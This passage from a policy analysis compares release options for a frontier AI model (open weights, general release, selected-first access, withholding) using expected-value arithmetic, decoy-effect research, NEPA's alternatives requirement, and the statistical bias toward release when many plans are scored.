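| Selected-first access | 90 − 1,000p | 89 | 70 | 40 | −10 |
| Limited public version | 85 − 1,200p | 83.8 | 61 | 25 | −35 |
| Limited public version, plus the full model for vetted users | 97 − 1,200p | 95.8 | 73 | 37 | −23 |
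| Open weights | 120 − 16,000p | 104 | −200 | −680 | −1,480 |

The analyst finds where one option overtakes another by setting their values equal. For the combination and selected-first access, 97 − 1,200p = 90 − 1,000p gives p = 3.5%. Open weights are best when p is below about 0.16%, the combination from there to 3.5%, selected-first access from 3.5% to 9%, and withholding above 9%.

General release, the "go" in the two-way choice, is never the best option. Open weights beat it below about 0.17% and the combination beats it above about 0.11%, so at least one of them always beats it. At 2%, a go/no-go meeting would approve general release, which is worth 20, even though the combination is worth 73.

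The ranking depends on these numbers. If the combination's benefits were 90 instead of 97, selected-first access would beat it at every p above zero. If the vetted users added 200p of harm, the combination would lose its lead when p reached 1.75% instead of 3.5%. With the earlier harm of 6,000p, open weights would lead until p reached about 0.48%. Commey's comparison of release policies was just as sensitive to its inputs. An analyst should therefore report the range of p in which each option leads, and which assumptions change that range, instead of a single ranking.

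The comparison should also consider how much would be lost by picking the wrong option. When p is 4%, selected-first access is worth 50 and the combination 49, so it makes little difference which one is chosen if advisers disagree about which side of 3.5% p falls on. Mistakes about open weights can lead to much larger losses. If p is 0.1%, a developer that chooses the combination instead of open weights loses about 8. If p is 1%, a developer that publishes the weights loses 125 compared with the combination, and it can't take them back. Even someone fairly sure that p is 0.1% should reject open weights if there is more than about a 6% chance that it is 1%.

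A fuller list of options also changes the value of further testing. In the section on waiting, p was equally likely to be 0.5% or 5%, and a perfect test that reduced benefits by 10 still raised the value of the best choice from 0 to 35. With all six options available, the developer can choose the combination immediately, for an average value of 64, while waiting for the test and then picking the best option averages only 55.5. Even an instant test with no lost benefits would add just 1.5, because the combination is nearly as good as selected-first access when p is 5%. A team with a short list may therefore gain more from looking for another option than from measuring p.

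### Which options can be struck out?

An option is dominated if another option is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Two options dominate the limited public version on its own. The combination has the same expected harm but 12 more in benefits, and selected-first access has higher benefits and lower harm.

General release is not dominated, because no single option is better at every value of p. An analyst can still drop it from the final comparison, because at each value of p at least one other option is better. This depends on keeping open weights on the list, since without them general release would be the best option when p is below about 0.11%.

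The analyst should keep a record of each discarded option and of what would make it worth considering again. For example, if the developer discovers that it can't vet users reliably, the combination and selected-first access are no longer available. The limited version, which had looked useless, then becomes the best option for any p between about 0.5% and 7%.

An option that looks dominated in the table may still be better in some other respect, because the table scores only benefits and the harm from a disaster. For example, a limited version treats all users alike and doesn't require the developer to decide who deserves the full model, so someone who cares about that has a reason to prefer it. Before removing a dominated option, the analyst should ask whether anyone who favours it values something that isn't in the table.

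### An extra option can mislead people

A longer list can do harm because people don't always ignore the options they don't want. It couldn't harm an ideal decision-maker, who would ignore those options and choose the best one, since the best of six options is at least as good as the best of any two of them.

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 business students to choose between products such as beers, cars and televisions, each described by two attributes. One beer might cost $1.80 and score 50 for quality, while another cost $2.60 and scored 70. Some students also saw a decoy, such as a third beer that cost $1.80 and scored 40. The decoy was plainly worse than the first beer but not plainly worse than the second, which cost more.

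Hardly any students chose the decoys, but on average a decoy raised the share choosing the product that dominated it by about 9 percentage points. For one car, the share rose from 44% to 66%. When the same students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the difference was only 3 points, perhaps because many repeated their earlier answers.

An option can also gain support by being in the middle. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, asked 372 students to choose between products that involved a trade-off. One was a calculator with 16 functions and a 3% chance of needing repair. When the alternatives had 24 and 32 functions and broke down more often, 26% chose it. When an 8-function calculator that rarely broke down replaced the 32-function one, the 16-function model became the middle option and 48% chose it. Across 11 products, becoming the middle option raised the share who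 chose it by an average of 17.5 percentage points.

Simonson got the same effect with products that nobody could buy. Students chose between a calculator battery that lasted 12 hours and one that lasted 14 but was more likely to corrode. When the list also showed an unavailable 16-hour battery, 40% chose the 12-hour one. When it showed an unavailable 10-hour battery instead, 66% did.

Someone could easily exploit this in a decision about a frontier model without saying anything false. A manager who wants general release could add open weights to the list, with no intention of choosing that option, to make general release look like a moderate position between publishing the weights and releasing nothing. Somebody who wants a two-year delay could likewise add a proposal to delete the weights.

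Researchers have disputed findings about decoys for more than a decade. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, ran 19 studies with more realistic products, such as drinks that people could taste, and found no decoy effect in any of them. The effect appeared when they described the options in numbers. In one experiment, a decoy doubled the share of people choosing a risky gamble, from 14% to 28%, when the chances of winning were printed as percentages, but made almost no difference when a shaded wheel showed the same chances.

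Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, agreed on their methods with a journal before collecting data from 2,293 people. They found the decoy effect in 23 of 24 ways of displaying the options, including some that used bar charts. But for three products with newly invented attribute values, the effect was statistically significant in only 11 of the 24, partly because each of these tests had less data. Lang (2026), in *Context effects in consumer decision-making*, reviewed 460 tests of context effects and concluded that the decoy and compromise effects have the best support. Real financial stakes strengthened the decoy effect and tended to weaken the compromise effect. People who knew the products well tended to be less susceptible to both.

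None of this research involved a company's board deciding about an AI model, so the percentages don't apply to that decision, but some of the conditions do. An option table like the one above describes everything in numbers, the format in which decoys work most reliably. A board also has to defend its choice to others, and in Simonson's study the decoy effect was about 17 points larger among students who expected their classmates to evaluate their decisions. However, a board usually has expert advice and more than a few minutes to decide.

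The precautions take little effort. Before the board sees the list, the analyst can move dominated options to an appendix, with the reasons. The analyst should also remove options that the developer would never carry out. Each board member can then write down a first choice from the shortened list before anyone presents the rest, so that the board can see whether adding a useless option changes anyone's mind.

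### Who controls the list?

Leaving options out is a simpler way to steer a decision than adding decoys. Fischhoff and colleagues warned that the promoters of a technology prefer a list made only of versions of "go". Such a list can look thorough. At a p of 10%, a developer could compare all five forms of release in the table and choose selected-first access, the most cautious, at −10. Withholding would be better, at 0, but nobody would notice that if it wasn't on the list. Opponents can steer the decision the same way by listing only pauses of different lengths.

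Whoever controls the list of options often does so long before the meeting. Ziosi and colleagues describe risk planning, the first stage of risk management, as the point when an organisation decides which impacts to emphasise, whom to consult and how to measure success. If the plan defines success as a launch by October, analysts will later find it hard to propose an option that takes until December.

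Fischhoff and colleagues also described how an option can be on the list without being seriously studied. Suppose a team spends three months studying general release and one afternoon studying selected-first access. Because nobody has examined the vetting, the team cautiously assumes an expected harm of 3,000p instead of 1,000p. At a p of 5%, selected-first access then scores −60 instead of the 40 it would have scored with proper study, and the developer withholds the model.

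An option can also score too well because it was studied too little. If the team had spent the afternoon listening to a salesperson for an identity-checking service, it might have assumed 300p. In both cases, the score reflects how much work went into the estimate, and a reader of the final table can't see that. Adding a column for the hours and evidence behind each estimate would help.

### Five tests of a list

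These questions can expose a weak list before anyone relies on it.

| Question | Sign of a problem | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Is "no" fully described? | The list just has "withhold" | State which staff may still use the model, who guards the weights and when the decision comes back |
| Is there an option that each main party would propose? | Nobody has asked network defenders, outside researchers or supporters of open weights | Ask each for one option in writing before the first meeting |
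| Is each option feasible for this decider? | The developer lists access for one country but can't check nationality | Build the checks, or remove the option |
| Has each option been studied equally? | One option has a 40-page report and another has a paragraph | Have the same people make a first estimate of every option, using the same form |
| Would a new option change the choice? | Somebody thinks of a better one within an hour | Add it and repeat the comparison |

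The second question is meant to find options that the developer's own staff wouldn't think of or wouldn't dare to suggest. For example, a network defender might ask for the model three months early, while a hospital might not care about the newest model but want a guarantee that the current one will stay available. Asking the question doesn't give every party a veto or a vote.

Claims of infeasibility need some care, because they are the easiest excuse for removing an unwelcome option. If a company can't check nationality today but may be able to in two months, an option that requires the check belongs on the list with a later starting date. The analyst should count a large loss of revenue as a cost of the option. The loss makes the option infeasible only if the company couldn't survive it. Feasibility also depends on who is deciding, since a regulator may be able to order a recall that the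 developer would never propose.

The team should study all the options equally in the first round, then concentrate on those close to winning. At a p of about 3%, another month studying selected-first access and the combination could be worthwhile, but another month on open weights would be wasted because that option would need to be hundreds of points better to win.

The fifth question concerns options that nobody has thought of. An analyst can't assess them, but can work out how good a new option would have to be to beat those on the list. In the example, each option's value follows a straight line and never rises as p rises. A new option of the same kind can therefore be best at some value of p only if it beats the current leader when p is 0 or at one of the three switching points.

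| p | Value of the current leader |
|---|---|
| 0 | 120 |
| 0.16% | About 95 |
| 3.5% | 55 |
| 9% | 0 |

Suppose someone proposes delaying the release by three months to improve the safeguards, and the delay would be worth 80 − 900p. Its value falls short at all four points (80, about 79, 48.5 and −1), so the team can drop the proposal after a few minutes of arithmetic, unless it thinks the estimates are badly wrong.

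Access for researchers only, worth 6 − 40p in an earlier example, is worth 2.4 at a p of 9%, so it beats both withholding and selected-first access. The list of six therefore fails the fifth test, even though it is three times as long as the go/no-go list. Omitting this option loses only 2 points at a p of 10%, but a developer that stopped at six options would have withheld the model from researchers who might have made the next one safer.

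### What environmental reviews require

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has required US federal agencies to list alternatives since 1970. Before an agency takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment, such as approving a railway, it must publish a detailed statement of the effects. In the amended text published by the Department of Energy (2025), the statement must cover "a reasonable range of alternatives". Each alternative must be technically and economically feasible and serve the proposal's "purpose and need". The statement must also analyse any negative environmental effects of taking no action.

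Two of these requirements match tests in the table: alternatives must be feasible, and the agency must describe what would happen if it said no. The second is a useful example for AI because a developer would have to describe the harm that withholding a model might cause, such as leaving defenders without a tool, as well as the harm it would prevent.

The phrase "purpose and need" is a weak point because a narrowly defined purpose can rule out alternatives. If an agency defines its purpose as building a railway along a particular valley, moving the freight by an existing line is no longer an alternative. A developer that defined its purpose as "making the model available to the public this year" could exclude selected-first access, research access and most forms of delay. A purpose such as "getting the benefits of this model at an acceptable risk" would keep all of these options.

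NEPA also doesn't require an agency to choose the best alternative. In May 2025 the Supreme Court called it a "purely procedural statute" in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (opinion as published by FindLaw). When somebody challenges a review as inadequate, a court's only role is to confirm that the agency has addressed the environmental consequences and the feasible alternatives. Judges must also defer to the agency about which details are relevant. *NEPA Without CEQ* (2026) similarly says that agencies have to consider environmental values carefully, but that the statute doesn't impose those values on every decision.

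Courts can still examine the list. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* includes the choice of alternatives among the issues people litigate. After *Seven County*, though, a challenger probably needs to show that the agency left out a feasible alternative, not just that it listed one but studied it badly.

A similar rule for frontier models would have modest effects. The developer would have to publish its options and its reasons, but could then choose any option it liked. That would still be an improvement, because outsiders now rarely know what a company considered. Critics could name missing options, and a regulator could compare companies' lists. But somebody other than the developer would have to check the list, and a court that defers to a public agency has less reason to defer to a company with a product to sell.

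### More options, more time and more excuses

NEPA also illustrates the main practical objection to long lists, that they take time. *Will NEPA Reform Actually Work This Time?* (Thomas, Howe and colleagues, 2026) calls it one of the most litigated federal statutes and probably the most heavily criticised. *The Price of Speed* (Xuereb, 2026) describes how the Supreme Court, the Trump administration and lawmakers from both parties moved to curtail the law in 2025, on the premise that environmental reviews hold up progress. Part of the pressure came from people who did not oppose environmental protection but wanted housing and public transport built faster. A slow review of AI models could lose support in the same way.

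But most of the gain comes from the first few options. At a p of 2%, adding selected-first access to the go/no-go choice raises the value of the best option from 20 to 70, and the other three options together raise it only to 73. At 5%, selected-first access adds 40 and the others add nothing. A team in a hurry could look for one good middle option, check it against the switching points and stop there. It can also set a closing date for proposals, so that opponents of a release can't delay it indefinitely by repeatedly suggesting new alternatives.

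The other objection, that a developer with enough options may always find one that seems to permit release, is harder to answer. An honest list doesn't always contain one, since all five forms of release in the table have negative value at a p of 10%. But estimates contain errors, and the option with the highest score is often the one whose value was overestimated most.

Suppose a developer draws up several release plans, each actually worth 10 less than withholding the model. Its estimates are unbiased, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 20. A single plan has a 31% chance of looking better than withholding. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one plan looks better is 67% with three plans and more than 97% with ten. Ten slight variations on one plan would share most of their errors, so the chance would be lower, but it would still grow with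 the number of plans, even if nobody cheated.

One remedy is to have different people re-estimate the winning plan with fresh evidence, and to release the model only if the plan still looks better than withholding. With ten plans, this cuts the chance of a mistaken release from 97% to about 30%, roughly what it was with a single plan. The developer has to commit in advance to withholding the model if the plan fails this second test. If it can instead keep re-estimating the plans that looked good the first time until one passes again, the chance of a mistaken release rises to 63%.
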